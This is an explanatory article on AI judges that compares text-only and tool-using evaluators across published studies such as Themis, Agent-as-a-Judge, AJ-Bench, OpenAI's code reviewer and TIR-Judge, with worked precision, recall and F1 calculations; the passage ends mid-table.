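# Tool-using and text-only AI judges: what each can know, and how to combine their verdicts

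## Judges that only read and judges that can check

An AI judge is a language model that follows grading instructions to evaluate another AI system's output, such as an answer, a piece of code or the record of what a software agent did. Developers adopted AI judges because older grading methods were too limited. Human graders are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the word sequences that an output shares with a reference text, are cheap and repeatable, but they assume the task has a formal target, and two good essays on the same subject may share few phrases. A language model can apply a written rubric to a task with no single right answer, and can quickly do so thousands of times. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the main reason for the spread of AI judges.

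Benchmark operators use judges' verdicts to score and rank models. During training, a judge's preferences serve as the model's reward, so systematic errors in the judge can shape the model's behavior. At run time, a system may generate several answers and keep the one a judge prefers. In code review, a judge can read a patch before a person merges it.

A verdict can be a score for one output (pointwise grading), a choice between two outputs (pairwise) or a choice of the best from a longer list (listwise). *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) adds checklist grading, which breaks a task into separate criteria. In its simplest version, the judge passes or fails the output on each one. Scores can be used to rank outputs, but a preference for answer A over answer B doesn't show whether either is good.

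### Two kinds of judge

Most AI judges only read. You and colleagues write such a judge, which the literature usually calls an LLM-as-a-judge, as a function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

A judge evaluates x, the evaluand, using a context C, and returns a verdict ŷ. The context contains the instructions, the rubric, and any reference answers or examples. Evaluand and context together form the packet. A text-only judge decides from the packet and from what the model learned in training. It may reason at length before it answers, but it cannot look anything up or run anything.

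*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this limitation of text-only judges with a poem. A user asks for at least 350 words on the beauty and uses of eucalyptus trees. The text-only judge puts the poem's length at 392 words and passes it. A second judge, which can run Python, writes a short script that splits the poem at spaces and counts 321 words, so it fails the poem. The script counts a hyphenated compound as one word, but a different counting rule would change the verdict only if it added at least 29 words.

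This example is only an illustration and does not show how often judges make such errors. It is also a mild case, because the packet contained the whole poem and the text-only judge lacked only a reliable way to count. In harder cases, the deciding fact is outside the packet, for instance in a file that an agent claims to have saved.

The judge with the interpreter works in a loop. You and colleagues describe it with four expressions:

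aₜ ∼ π(· | sₜ),  oₜ = Ω(aₜ),  sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ),  ŷ = g(s_T)

The starting state s₀ holds the packet. At step t, a policy π chooses an action aₜ based on the current state. The action returns an observation oₜ, which the update u adds to the state. When checking stops at step T, the function g turns the accumulated state into a verdict. For the poem, s₀ is the user's request and the poem, a₀ is the script, and o₀ is the number 321. The next state s₁ contains all of these, and g only has to compare 321 with 350.

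A judge that uses tools still has to read. In the longer version of the example, the judge determines by reading that the text is in verse and about eucalyptus trees, and uses Python only to check the length. It also copies the poem into its script, so if the copy dropped a stanza, the script would count the copy correctly but give the wrong length for the original.

### Votes and personas

A developer who distrusts one judge may ask five, or may give the same model five roles, such as critic, scientist and member of the public. Combining their verdicts can average out individual quirks, but it does not turn text-only judges into a tool-using one. Each judge computes its own J(x, C) from the same x and C, so any vote or average over their answers is still a function of x and C. If all five estimate the length of the poem, their combined answer is still an estimate rather than a count.

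You et al. use a similar distinction to decide which systems to include in their survey. To qualify, a judge must perform an explicit check and use the result in its verdict. The check can be a fixed retrieval step or a test run before judgment. The survey excludes systems that only take a vote over independent overall scores, have different personas score the same object, or plan checks without carrying them out.

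Their category, Agent-as-a-Judge, is wider than tool use. It includes debates in which one model criticises another's assessment and the second model then reconsiders, even if neither consults anything beyond the packet. ChatEval, a system in which several personas discuss the quality of an answer, therefore qualifies. Yu reports that ChatEval's debates improved correlation with human ratings by roughly 10 to 16% over a single prompted model, but the gain comes from better use of the packet. A tool-using judge, in the narrower sense, receives at least one observation from a tool, such as the output of a program, the contents of a file or a retrieved passage.

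### Access to evidence and choice of action

Designers can separate two properties of tool-using judges that descriptions often treat as one. Access is whether a given observation reaches the judge, and control is the judge's ability to choose which observations to seek.

Suppose a software team runs its test suite on every patch and pastes the log into the judge's packet. The judge makes no choices and only computes J(x, C′), where C′ is the old context plus the log, so it is text-only by the definition above. Yet it has the same test results as an agent that decided to run the suite itself. Whether this arrangement counts as a tool-using judge depends on whether we classify the model, which only reads, or the whole pipeline, which also runs the tests. It would count for You and colleagues, who classify whole protocols.

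Judges differ in how much they control their own procedure. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You et al., 2026) distinguishes judges that follow a prescribed sequence of checks, those that adapt a plan to the case before they begin, and those that revise their procedure as observations come in. An earlier version, also from 2026, sorted systems by autonomy instead: procedural judges follow a predefined workflow, reactive ones choose their next step based on intermediate feedback, and self-evolving ones also rewrite their own rubrics. Neither scheme measures the quality of a judge's evidence, since a procedural judge may have excellent evidence and a highly autonomous one may search in the wrong place.

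Letting a judge choose its own checks helps when nobody could have planned the necessary check in advance. For example, an agent that notices an odd import in a patch can open the imported file, even if the designers of the test suite didn't foresee that failure. But the judge then has to choose well, and Xu and colleagues train their judge to do this. It can make at most three tool calls per case, and it gets the full reward only if its verdict is correct, its output is well formed and its code runs without error. To discourage needless calls, they withhold the full reward on prompts about safety or general helpfulness if the judge calls any tool.

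### Themis and the first agent judges

The loop entered AI judging through reward models, the scoring models that developers use in training. A conventional reward model takes a question x and an answer y and returns a single number r(x, y). Its developers train it on pairs in which one answer, y_w, is better than the other, y_l, and minimise the loss −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the better answer's score rises relative to the worse one's. All the model's knowledge of the world is in its weights, so it cannot look up yesterday's weather.

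*Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) introduces Themis, a reward model that calls tools before it scores. Themis first generates a "thought" about whether it needs a tool, then an "action", which is the tool call, and receives an "observation" in return. It then writes a rationale that draws this material together, and a final layer converts the result into a reward. The seven tools included a calculator, a code interpreter, a translator and Google search.

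Li and colleagues compared Themis with a conventional reward model built on the same base, Vicuna-7B. They measured how often each model gave the better answer in a pair the higher score, so guessing would give 50%. With one model trained on all the tools together, Themis scored 93.3% and the conventional model 75.6%, but the results varied widely by tool. On translation items, Themis scored 90.9%, while the conventional model scored 33.7%, well below chance. On calculator items, the conventional model already scored 94.2%, which left little room for improvement, and Themis scored 98.1%. On search items, Themis did worse than the conventional model, scoring 64.9% against 72.4%. Li and colleagues also organised the test set around the tools, so the overall gain is a poor guide to everyday grading.

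Li and colleagues also tested whether Themis used its observations. They took cases that it had judged correctly and altered what the tool returned, for example from "Sunny" to "Raining", so that the right answer became wrong. Accuracy against the new labels dropped only marginally. The scores followed the observation, as a designer would want from a tool-using judge, but this also implies that a faulty tool would lead the judge to a wrong verdict.

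*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and moved from judging single answers to whole software projects. Its benchmark, DevAI, contains 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements. One task is to build a system that recognises emotion in speech, and one of its requirements is that the recognition accuracy appear in a particular text file. Requirements depend on one another; for example, a program must load the data before it can plot results. Three coding systems, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted every task, each running on GPT-4o with 30 minutes per task.

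Three of the paper's own authors then served as experts and passed or failed each requirement. They first worked alone, and pairs of them disagreed on roughly 10 to 30% of the verdicts. They then argued through the differences to reach a consensus, which became the reference for every other judge. This standard is careful but not infallible, since two of the experts reported that they had graded the first round without running the code.

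Zhuge and colleagues designed their judge with eight modules and kept five in the best version. These map the project's files, locate the ones relevant to a requirement, read them, retrieve passages from the log of the coding system's actions, and decide whether the requirement is met. None of the five, as described, executes code. They dropped the planning module because its decisions were unstable, and the memory module because one wrong verdict tended to cause errors in later ones. The judge that gave the field its name was closer to a fixed pipeline with good access to files than to an agent that chooses its own actions.

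Without the action logs, this judge agreed with the experts' consensus on 88.5% of requirements for MetaGPT, 83.9% for GPT-Pilot and 90.4% for OpenHands. The text-only judge agreed on 84.2%, 65.3% and 60.4%, respectively. Individual experts averaged between 85% and 89%, but they had an advantage because they had helped write the consensus.

When Zhuge and colleagues added the action logs to the text-only judge's material, the judge gained about ten points on OpenHands and seven on GPT-Pilot but lost fifteen on MetaGPT. More evidence did not reliably help a judge that had to find the relevant part unaided. They also tested their own judge on the OpenHands projects, adding one component at a time. With only the question module, it agreed with the experts 65.0% of the time. The file map raised this to 76.0%, the ability to read files to 82.2%, and the module that locates the right file to 90.4%.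 Much of the benefit came from selecting relevant evidence, even though a fixed routine did the selecting.

### Measuring a judge

Agreement with a reference is also called accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct. It can make a judge look better than it is when one outcome is much more common than the other. The experts found that MetaGPT had met only 22% of its requirements, so a judge that marked every requirement as unmet without reading anything would have scored 78% there, not far below the text-only judge's 84%.

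Three other measures guard against this. Take "requirement met" as the positive outcome.

- Precision is the share of the requirements passed by the judge that really were met.
- Recall is the share of the requirements really met that the judge passed.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low whenever either one is low.

Zhuge and colleagues plot precision against recall without listing the individual values, but their reported percentages are enough to calculate them for OpenHands. The percentages fit a total of 366 verdicts, one more than the stated number of requirements. The experts passed 157 and the agent judge passed 156, and they disagreed on 35, so the agent judge must have wrongly failed 18 and wrongly passed 17. By the same arithmetic, the text-only judge wrongly failed 130 and wrongly passed 15.

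| OpenHands, without action logs | Text-only judge | Agent judge |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements passed | 42 | 156 |
| Of these, met according to the experts | 27 | 139 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Precision | 64% | 89% |
| Recall | 17% | 89% |
| F1 | 27% | 89% |

The text-only judge was mainly too harsh, rejecting five out of six requirements that the experts considered met. Neither accuracy alone nor totals show this. On individual requirements, the agent judge disagreed with the experts in nearly 10% of cases and the text-only judge in nearly 40%. Yu reports these rates as 0.3% and 31%, but those figures are differences in the overall share of requirements passed, where wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out.

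Precision and recall also depend on which outcome counts as positive. The text-only judge looks much better for a team that mainly wants to catch unmet requirements. It flagged 194 of the 209 requirements that the experts had failed, but also 130 that were met.

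## What a judge gains when the decisive fact is missing from the text

The main reason for giving a judge tools can be set out as a short argument:

1. The correct verdict depends on some fact.
2. The packet does not contain that fact.
3. The judge's model did not learn it in training.
4. Therefore a judge that only reads cannot establish the fact, however carefully it reads.

You et al. describe two kinds of missing fact. One is the state of a system, such as the contents of a database after an agent has worked on it. The other is knowledge of the world that the model lacks, such as whether a dosage in a medical report matches current prescribing information. A judge that must rely on its own knowledge may also mark down a valid method just because it is unfamiliar.

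Take all the cases that look the same to a text-only judge, and let q be the share of them in which the evaluand is good. The judge cannot tell these cases apart, so it does best by giving them all the likelier verdict, which is right in a share max(q, 1 − q) of them. Careful reading cannot raise its accuracy on these cases above that ceiling. The ceiling is 60% when q is 0.6, but when q is 0.95 the judge can be right 95% of the time without seeing the deciding fact. The height of the ceiling therefore depends on how much the packet reveals about whether the evaluand is good.

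### Clues, fuller packets and remembered facts

A judge can often learn a lot from the record of an agent's work. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for tool-using judges, describes an agent that had to find a particular mathematics paper and rename its file to answer.html. The agent read 51 papers but never renamed a file. A judge with access to the folder can confirm that answer.html doesn't exist, but a text-only judge could also work this out by reading the agent's actions carefully.

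Another agent had to move an image to the right side of a slide. Its record lists mouse clicks, screen coordinates and the names of screenshot files, and includes a long drag to the right. That makes success likely, but the agent might have dragged the wrong object or dropped the image too early. The tool-using judge checked the live program and found the image's left edge at 930 pixels, right of the slide's midpoint at about 834.

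The pipeline could have supplied the same number by adding the final position of every object on the slide to the packet. But extra material can make a text-only judge less accurate, as the action logs did on MetaGPT's projects in Zhuge and colleagues' test.

The fact may also be in the model's training data. In one search task, a user asks for films that opened on the same day in the United States and mainland China in 2024, and the answer includes *The Beekeeper*, dated January 12. A text-only judge might have learned both release dates in training. The tool-using judge opened the cited pages and found one that listed both dates.

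Even if all three premises hold, the argument shows only that reading the text is not enough. For a tool to help, it must have access to the fact, and the judge must request the right observation and interpret it correctly. How much tools help in practice therefore has to be measured.

### How AJ-Bench tests judges

AJ-Bench contains 155 tasks, taken from existing benchmarks in three domains, and 516 trajectories, each the record of one attempt at a task. In the 61 search tasks, agents look up information on the web. In the 42 data tasks, they reorganise files or change a Postgres database, and in the 52 office tasks they edit PowerPoint, Word or Excel documents by mouse and keyboard. Shi and colleagues removed office tasks with subjective instructions and search tasks with short, easily checked answers, so the benchmark favours cases where an outside fact decides the verdict.

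For the data and office tasks, the agent's recorded actions are replayed in a fresh environment, and the judge can inspect the final state by listing folders, querying the database or clicking through the document. For the search tasks, the judge uses a browser on the live web, where pages may fail to load.

The success-or-failure labels come from several sources. Human annotators labelled the 156 deep-search trajectories, which involve several dependent steps of research. For the data and office tasks, scripts from the original benchmarks produced the labels and people checked them. But for the 27 wide-search trajectories, which collect many items into a table, the labels come from a majority vote of six language models. One of the six, GPT-5, is also one of the judges in the results. If the six models share a mistake, a judge that reaches the correct verdict will be marked wrong.

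### The gains and their spread

Shi and colleagues tested thirteen models as text-only judges, but their main comparison gives tools to only two of them because of the cost: GPT-5-mini at its low reasoning setting and DeepSeek-V3.2. The scores below are F1, averaged over three runs, with success as the positive outcome. Gains are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Task type | GPT-5-mini, text-only → tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, text-only → tools | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, text-only | Passing everything |
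|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 60.8 → 65.9 (+5.1) | 63.7 → 72.5 (+8.8) | 72.7 | 64 |
| Deep search | 68.4 → 75.7 (+7.3) | 62.9 → 82.1 (+19.2) | 81.3 | 80 |
| Files | 60.4 → 67.5 (+7.1) | 60.3 → 72.6 (+12.3) | 75.7 | 62 |
| Postgres | 65.5 → 67.3 (+1.8) | 66.3 → 72.7 (+6.4) | 73.2 | 64 |
| PowerPoint | 45.1 → 76.3 (+31.2) | 58.4 → 83.1 (+24.8) | 76.1 | 67 |
| Word | 48.4 → 72.2 (+23.8) | 69.8 → 78.6 (+8.9) | 72.1 | 67 |
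| Excel | 64.4 → 81.9 (+17.5) | 70.1 → 79.7 (+9.6) | 74.3 | 67 |
| Average | 59.0 → 72.4 (+13.4) | 64.5 → 77.3 (+12.9) | 75.1 | 67 |

Both models improved on every type of task, most on PowerPoint and least on Postgres. This fits the idea of a ceiling, because a list of clicks shows little about how a finished slide looks, whereas an agent's database commands largely describe what it changed.

The last column shows the F1 of an imaginary judge that passes every case, calculated from the error rates that Shi and colleagues report. Its recall is 100% and its precision is p, the share of cases that deserve to pass, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). On the office tasks, p is one half, which gives an F1 of 67%. Only four of the thirteen text-only judges beat this imaginary judge's average.

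F1 therefore exaggerates some of the gains. On PowerPoint, text-only GPT-5-mini wrongly failed two thirds of the successful trajectories, which lowers F1 sharply. Its accuracy there rose from about 60% to 78% with tools, a gain of 18 points, compared with 31 on F1. A fairer measure averages the share of good cases passed and the share of bad cases failed, so a judge that passes everything scores only 50. On this measure, tools still raise GPT-5-mini from about 61 to 73 across the seven task types, and DeepSeek from about 65 to 75.

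The two models improved in different ways. With tools, DeepSeek wrongly failed 9% of the successful file trajectories, down from 30%, but it still passed 49% of the failed ones, down from 50%. A team that wanted to block faulty work would have gained almost nothing from the tools on these tasks. On deep search, DeepSeek's rate of wrong passes rose from 21% to 36%. GPT-5-mini became better at catching failures on several task types, and on Excel its rate of wrong passes fell from 37% to 9%.

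### A stronger reader against a weaker judge with tools

Shi and colleagues' results contradict their claim that their tool-using judges consistently outperform the best text-only ones. Text-only Gemini 3 Pro Preview averaged 75.1, above tool-using GPT-5-mini at 72.4 and slightly below tool-using DeepSeek at 77.3. Gemini was slightly ahead of tool-using DeepSeek on wide search, files and Postgres but five to seven points behind on the three office tasks, perhaps because a strong judge can reconstruct a folder from a log of commands more easily than a slide from a list of clicks.

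This comparison is between different models, so it doesn't show how much Gemini 3 Pro itself would gain from tools. In a smaller follow-up test, a related model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, gained about four points on wide search, two on files and twelve on PowerPoint. Shi and colleagues ran the same test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7. Across the four models, tools helped in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5 on files, where its score fell from 69.8 to 62.7.

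The software that connects a model to its tools also affects its score. Shi and colleagues tried another framework, ReAct, which makes the model write out its reasoning before each action. With ReAct, GPT-5-mini scored 51.1 on wide search, almost ten points below its text-only score. DeepSeek scored 95.2 on PowerPoint with ReAct, up from 83.1 with the original framework.

Many of these differences are uncertain. For each of the two main models, the 95% confidence intervals with and without tools overlap on three of the seven task types. These intervals reflect only the variation between three runs on the same trajectories. A different selection of tasks could change the results further, and there are only 12 Word tasks.

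The two judges also differ in more than their access to tools. In the office tasks, the text-only judge gets the instruction, the list of actions and five short guidelines. The tool-using judge gets several pages of advice, such as to judge the result rather than the method, and to look through all the relevant slides or sheets before failing an attempt. Some of the gain on PowerPoint may come from this advice. Shi and colleagues also did not test a text-only judge that was given the final state of the document, so their results cannot separate the benefit of seeing that state from the benefit of choosing what to inspect.

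### Finding the fact and using it

Shi and colleagues also varied the limit on DeepSeek's rounds of interaction with the environment. F1 rose with the limit on every task type tested, most steeply when the limit was low. Longer sessions helped most on Word and PowerPoint tasks, probably because a judge has to click through a document to see all of it.

Extra reasoning improved scores less reliably. GPT-5-mini with tools averaged 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. DeepSeek scored 77.3 without its thinking mode and 77.1 with it.

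Giving a judge more kinds of input did not always help. In the office tasks, a judge can look at screenshots or at the accessibility tree, a text list of the elements on the screen and their positions. Shi and colleagues tried each alone and both together, with GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Screenshots alone worked best for Word, and the combination worked best for Excel. For PowerPoint, the tree alone did about as well as the combination.

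DeepSeek's mistakes help explain why access to tools isn't enough. On the file tasks, 56% of its errors came from misinterpreting what a tool returned and 37% from faulty reasoning about correct evidence. About 5% came from failing to call a necessary tool and 2% from calling the wrong one. The first two categories made up more than three quarters of the errors on every task type, so most mistakes happened after the judge had gathered evidence.

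In one case, an agent had to fix a bug in a program for recognising three-dimensional objects, and changed the wrong line. The judge read the whole file, so the deciding fact was in its context, but it concentrated on the agent's edit and never checked the layer that contained the bug.

In another case, the task was to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder. The agent left one copy of each in place. The judge compared the files and correctly identified seven pairs. It considered the strict reading of the instruction, under which every copy had to move, but accepted the agent's looser reading as defensible. The benchmark's script required the strict one. The judge had used its tools to establish where the files were, but it could not use them to determine what the instruction meant.

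In the answer.html case, the error came even later. The judge looked for the file, found that it did not exist and wrote that the agent had failed to create it, but the recorded verdict was a pass. Shi and colleagues suspect that the judge ran out of tokens before giving a final verdict, or that the software mistook an earlier statement for the verdict.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request, which a reviewer examines before anyone merges it. The diff lists the lines added and removed. It may look correct even though a function elsewhere in the repository, which the diff does not show, depends on the old behaviour.

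*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI dealt with this in its own reviewer. Most earlier automated reviewers received only the diff, sometimes with a little surrounding code, so they were fast but often missed how a change interacted with its dependencies. GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI gave it the whole repository and let it execute code. Further training on code review improved the results again. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), the trained model, GPT-5-Codex, follows dependencies through the codebase and runs the code and its tests.

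To measure the change, OpenAI had experienced software engineers rate comments on recent commits from popular open-source repositories for correctness and importance. Trębacz and colleagues plot precision and recall as curves without giving the values, so their written account shows that performance improved but not by how much. They report that GPT-5.1-Codex outperformed GPT-5 on both measures, but that comparison combines the effects of a newer, specially trained model, repository access and other supporting software. The test of GPT-5 with and without tools is cleaner, but it added the repository and code execution together, and the gain may have come largely from reading more files.

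OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall to get higher precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as:

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

Suppose that checking a comment takes a developer 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. If catching the bug would save three hours, the comment is worth posting when the bug is more than 15% likely to be real. If it would save only 20 minutes, that threshold rises to 75%. A text-only reviewer that gives the smaller bug a 40% chance of being real should therefore not post the comment. A reviewer that can run the code may be able to confirm the bug or rule it out, which lets it report more real bugs without raising more false alarms.

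By October 2025, the system was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and more than 80% of reactions to comments were positive. It commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written ones. These figures indicate precision only roughly, because an author may ignore a correct comment or make an unnecessary change to satisfy a wrong one. They also cover only the reviewer with tools, with no diff-only reviewer for comparison.

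Recall is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in real code. OpenAI tested GPT-5.1-Codex on issues that an earlier version of the reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The model found many of them again, even with a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code. But as Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge, such a test cannot show whether any new issues the model reports are correct. It also leaves out any bug that both the earlier reviewer and the people checking it had missed.

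OpenAI developed the reviewer, sells access to it and carried out these measurements itself. It also struggled to find a reliable standard to measure against. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to assess comments on code they did not maintain. She had dismissed comments on her own code and discovered only after an hour's investigation that the reviewer was right. The engineers who graded the reviewer may have lacked some of the facts that are also missing for a reviewer that sees only the diff.

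Even with access to the repository, as Trębacz pointed out, the reviewer does not know what the developer intended and often cannot reach the full environment in which the code will run. It can run a function and see that it returns an empty list, but it may still have to guess whether the developer wanted one.

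## When tools add little to a judge's accuracy

In many grading tasks, the packet contains everything needed to determine the verdict. A maths problem and its proposed solution are enough to determine whether the solution is right, and so are a fully specified programming puzzle and a proposed program. If a judge runs Python on such a packet, the output depends only on the packet, so a sufficiently careful reader could have worked it out. A text-only judge could therefore reach 100% accuracy, and tools can help only to the extent that it falls short.

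Strong text-only judges are sometimes nearly as accurate as judges that can run code. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that could not run anything. It gave them a competition programming problem with two programs, one that passed all the unit tests and one that failed at least one. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct program 82% of the time overall, 99% of the time on easy pairs and 62% on hard ones. Some of that gap is built in, because the researchers sorted the pairs by how many leading judges got them right. On the easy pairs, running the code could have added only about one percentage point.

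Tools can also turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. Let a be the accuracy of the text-only judge, f the share of its errors that tools correct, and b the share of its correct verdicts that tools overturn. The change in accuracy is:

Δ = (1 − a)f − ab

Suppose tools correct half of a judge's errors and overturn 5% of its correct verdicts. A judge that starts at 63% accuracy gains about 15 points, while one that starts at 97% loses about three.

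### A judge with a fallback

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, designed a judge to use tools where they help and leave other verdicts alone. The researchers, from Cambridge and Apple, had it choose the better of two responses in four steps:

1. **Domain assessment.** A language model answers set questions about each response, such as whether the text might benefit from running code. Its answers determine which tools to run.
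2. **Tool run.** A fact checker splits the response into single claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, and searches the web for support. A code tool executes programs and can write extra tests. A maths checker uses the same interpreter with different instructions.
3. **Final decision.** A model reads the request, both responses and the tool results, then picks a response and explains why.
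4. **Fallback.** If no tool looks useful, the system skips the tool run and final decision and returns the verdict of an ordinary text-only judge. If tools look useful for only one of the two responses, it falls back half the time, at random.

The judges ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o. These are older models, so the gains may not be the same size with current ones.

Findeis and colleagues compared the system with several text-only judges. The simplest prompt was just an instruction to pick the better text. Another, from the ArenaHard benchmark, was longer and had the judge write its own answer before comparing the two responses. Scores are the percentage of pairs on which the judge agreed with the reference label, so guessing would give 50%.

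### Long factual answers

For the factual test, GPT-4o mini wrote two answers to each of 100 questions, and the researchers inserted one to three wrong names, dates or numbers into one answer of each pair. GPT-4o with the simple prompt agreed with the labels 63% of the time, and tools raised this to 81%. With the ArenaHard prompt, agreement was 78% without tools and only 80% with them.

The better prompt therefore added 15 points without any search. GPT-4o had probably learned many of the relevant facts in training, and writing its own answer first may have helped it retrieve them. The remaining two-point gain is about two pairs out of 100.

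The two results with tools are close partly because Findeis and colleagues reused the same tool runs and final decisions for both. They changed only the fallback judge, which the system needed on 2.2% of these pairs. Accuracy with tools was about 80% whichever text-only judge the system started with, so the apparent benefit of tools depended mainly on how accurate that judge was on its own.

Three human annotators also compared the answers. They called 18% of the pairs ties and agreed with the labels on 77% of the rest, slightly less often than the GPT-4o judge did with the better prompt and no tools.

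### Mathematics and code

The mathematical results varied with the choice of problems. One test used 116 school-level word problems that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, pairing each wrong solution with the correct one. The tool-using judges reached only about 56% accuracy, and the text-only judge with the ArenaHard prompt beat all of them. With so few pairs, 56% is hard to distinguish from guessing. The selection also made the test unusually hard for GPT-4o, which had to reject its own answer in every pair.

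Tools also brought the two judges almost level on RewardMATH, a set of 483 problems, raising the ArenaHard judge from 87.9% to 92.6% and the simple one from 75.4% to 92.8%.

The largest gains came on 310 competition programming problems, where the judge had to choose between a reference solution and a failed attempt by GPT-4. With tools, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy rose from 31% to 71%, and the ArenaHard judge's from 38% to 72%. But the text-only judges scored well below the 50% expected from guessing because they usually preferred GPT-4's faulty program. Findeis and colleagues suggest that language models may favour text that resembles their own. Reversing every verdict of the text-only GPT-3.5-Turbo judge would have given 69%, nearly matching its score with tools. Part of its 40-point gain therefore came from removing the bias towards GPT-4's program, and with tools it was 21 points better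 than guessing.

Easy programming tasks gave the opposite result. On pairs from HumanEval, a collection of short coding exercises, the GPT-4-class judges already scored above 97% without tools, and tools lowered agreement by up to nine points. The judges had less than three points to gain, and a nine-point drop means that a judge reversed more than 9% of its correct verdicts. Findeis and colleagues think noise from the code-execution pipeline may be responsible.

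### When the fallback made the wrong choice

Findeis and colleagues also tested the system on 1,554 pairs about general chat and safety, which its tools were not built to handle. No judge lost as much as two points of agreement, and the GPT-3.5-Turbo judge improved slightly. The system returned the text-only verdict on 73.9% of these pairs, so any loss must come from the other 26%, where agreement could have fallen by as much as seven points.

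The researchers read 30 of the cases in which the system used tools and chose the wrong response. In nine, it had picked an unsuitable tool. For example, when a user made a dangerous request, the better response was a refusal, but the system checked both responses for factual accuracy and preferred the more accurate one. The text-only judge was also wrong in 18 of the 30 cases, including six of the nine with an unsuitable tool. Findeis and colleagues recommend activating a tool only for a narrow set of tasks where developers are confident it helps.

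When GPT-4o had a code interpreter and web search but used the ordinary judging prompts instead of the four-step procedure, its accuracy did not improve notably on any of the four datasets tested, and on some it fell. With the ArenaHard prompt, it often failed to give a verdict in the required format. GPT-4o needed a procedure for deciding when to use the tools and how to bring the results into its decision.

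### Training a judge to use code

Training can replace some of this guidance. Xu and colleagues built TIR-Judge (TIR stands for "tool-integrated reasoning") by training two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to judge with a Python interpreter. The roughly 26,000 training examples covered mathematics, code, instruction following, chat and safety.

For each example, the model makes eight attempts at a judgment. Each attempt earns a reward R:

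- R = 1 if the verdict is correct and the attempt also meets the format and code conditions described earlier.
- R = 0.1 if the verdict is correct but the format or the code fails.
- R = 0 if the verdict is wrong.

The training algorithm then compares each attempt with the others in its group:

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of the eight attempts score 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempts get an advantage A of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the others less likely. The algorithm skips examples where the eight verdicts are all right or all wrong. It also leaves the interpreter's output out of the training loss so that the model doesn't memorise results.

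The reward depends on whether the code ran, but not on whether it tested the right thing. An attempt that runs an irrelevant script and guesses the verdict correctly still earns the full reward. Training discourages irrelevant scripts only indirectly, because relevant scripts should lead to more correct verdicts over many examples.

Xu and colleagues trained two versions. TIR-Judge-Distill first learns to imitate about 10,000 successful judgments by a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and is then trained with reinforcement learning. TIR-Judge-Zero, which has no teacher model, alternates reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on its own correct attempts, favouring those with the fewest tool calls.

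The table compares Qwen3-8B before and after training. Scores are the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the better response.

| Benchmark | Text-only, untrained | Python, untrained | Python, trained (TIR-Judge-Zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness (mixed reasoning tasks) | 65.5 | 65.7 | 75.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 61.3 | 52.5 | 68.9 |
| CodeJudgeBench (code) | 60.8 | 54.9 | 69.3 |
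| RewardBench (general) | 87.0 | 86.2 | 89.1 |
| RM-Bench (subtle errors, varied style) | 77.9 | 77.3 | 83.7 |
| JudgeBench (objective correctness) | 67.5 | 65.9 | 72.0 |

The untrained model scored lower with a Python interpreter on five of the six benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, also scored lower with it on five of them, but gained about three points on PPE Correctness. Xu and colleagues explain that Gemini sometimes made too many tool calls and reached the turn limit before finishing.

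The last column combines the effects of the interpreter and the training. To separate them, Xu and colleagues trained another copy of the judge on the same data with code execution switched off. The copy that could run Python did better on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only copy did slightly better on chat and safety. They plot these results without exact values, but the comparison is their strongest evidence that the tool itself contributed to the gains.

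The tool also has to suit the criterion. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of several responses, the 8B TIR-Judge-Zero scored 84.1 on mathematics, compared with 74.9 for Claude Opus 4. On factual accuracy it scored 64.8, compared with 82.7 for Claude Opus 4. Python can recalculate a sum, but it doesn't supply facts that a small model lacks. Averaged over all five categories, TIR-Judge-Zero scored 73.4 and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5.

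### A survey's comparison of small judges

You et al. compared the scores of several small judges, using published results where they existed and running the missing tests themselves. They found "no uniform agentic advantage". The table shows their figures for the four judges with tools and for three text-only judges trained to reason before choosing.

| Judge | Tools | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
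| TIR-Judge | Yes | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model | Yes | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| VerifiAgent | Yes | 60.4 | 45.5 |
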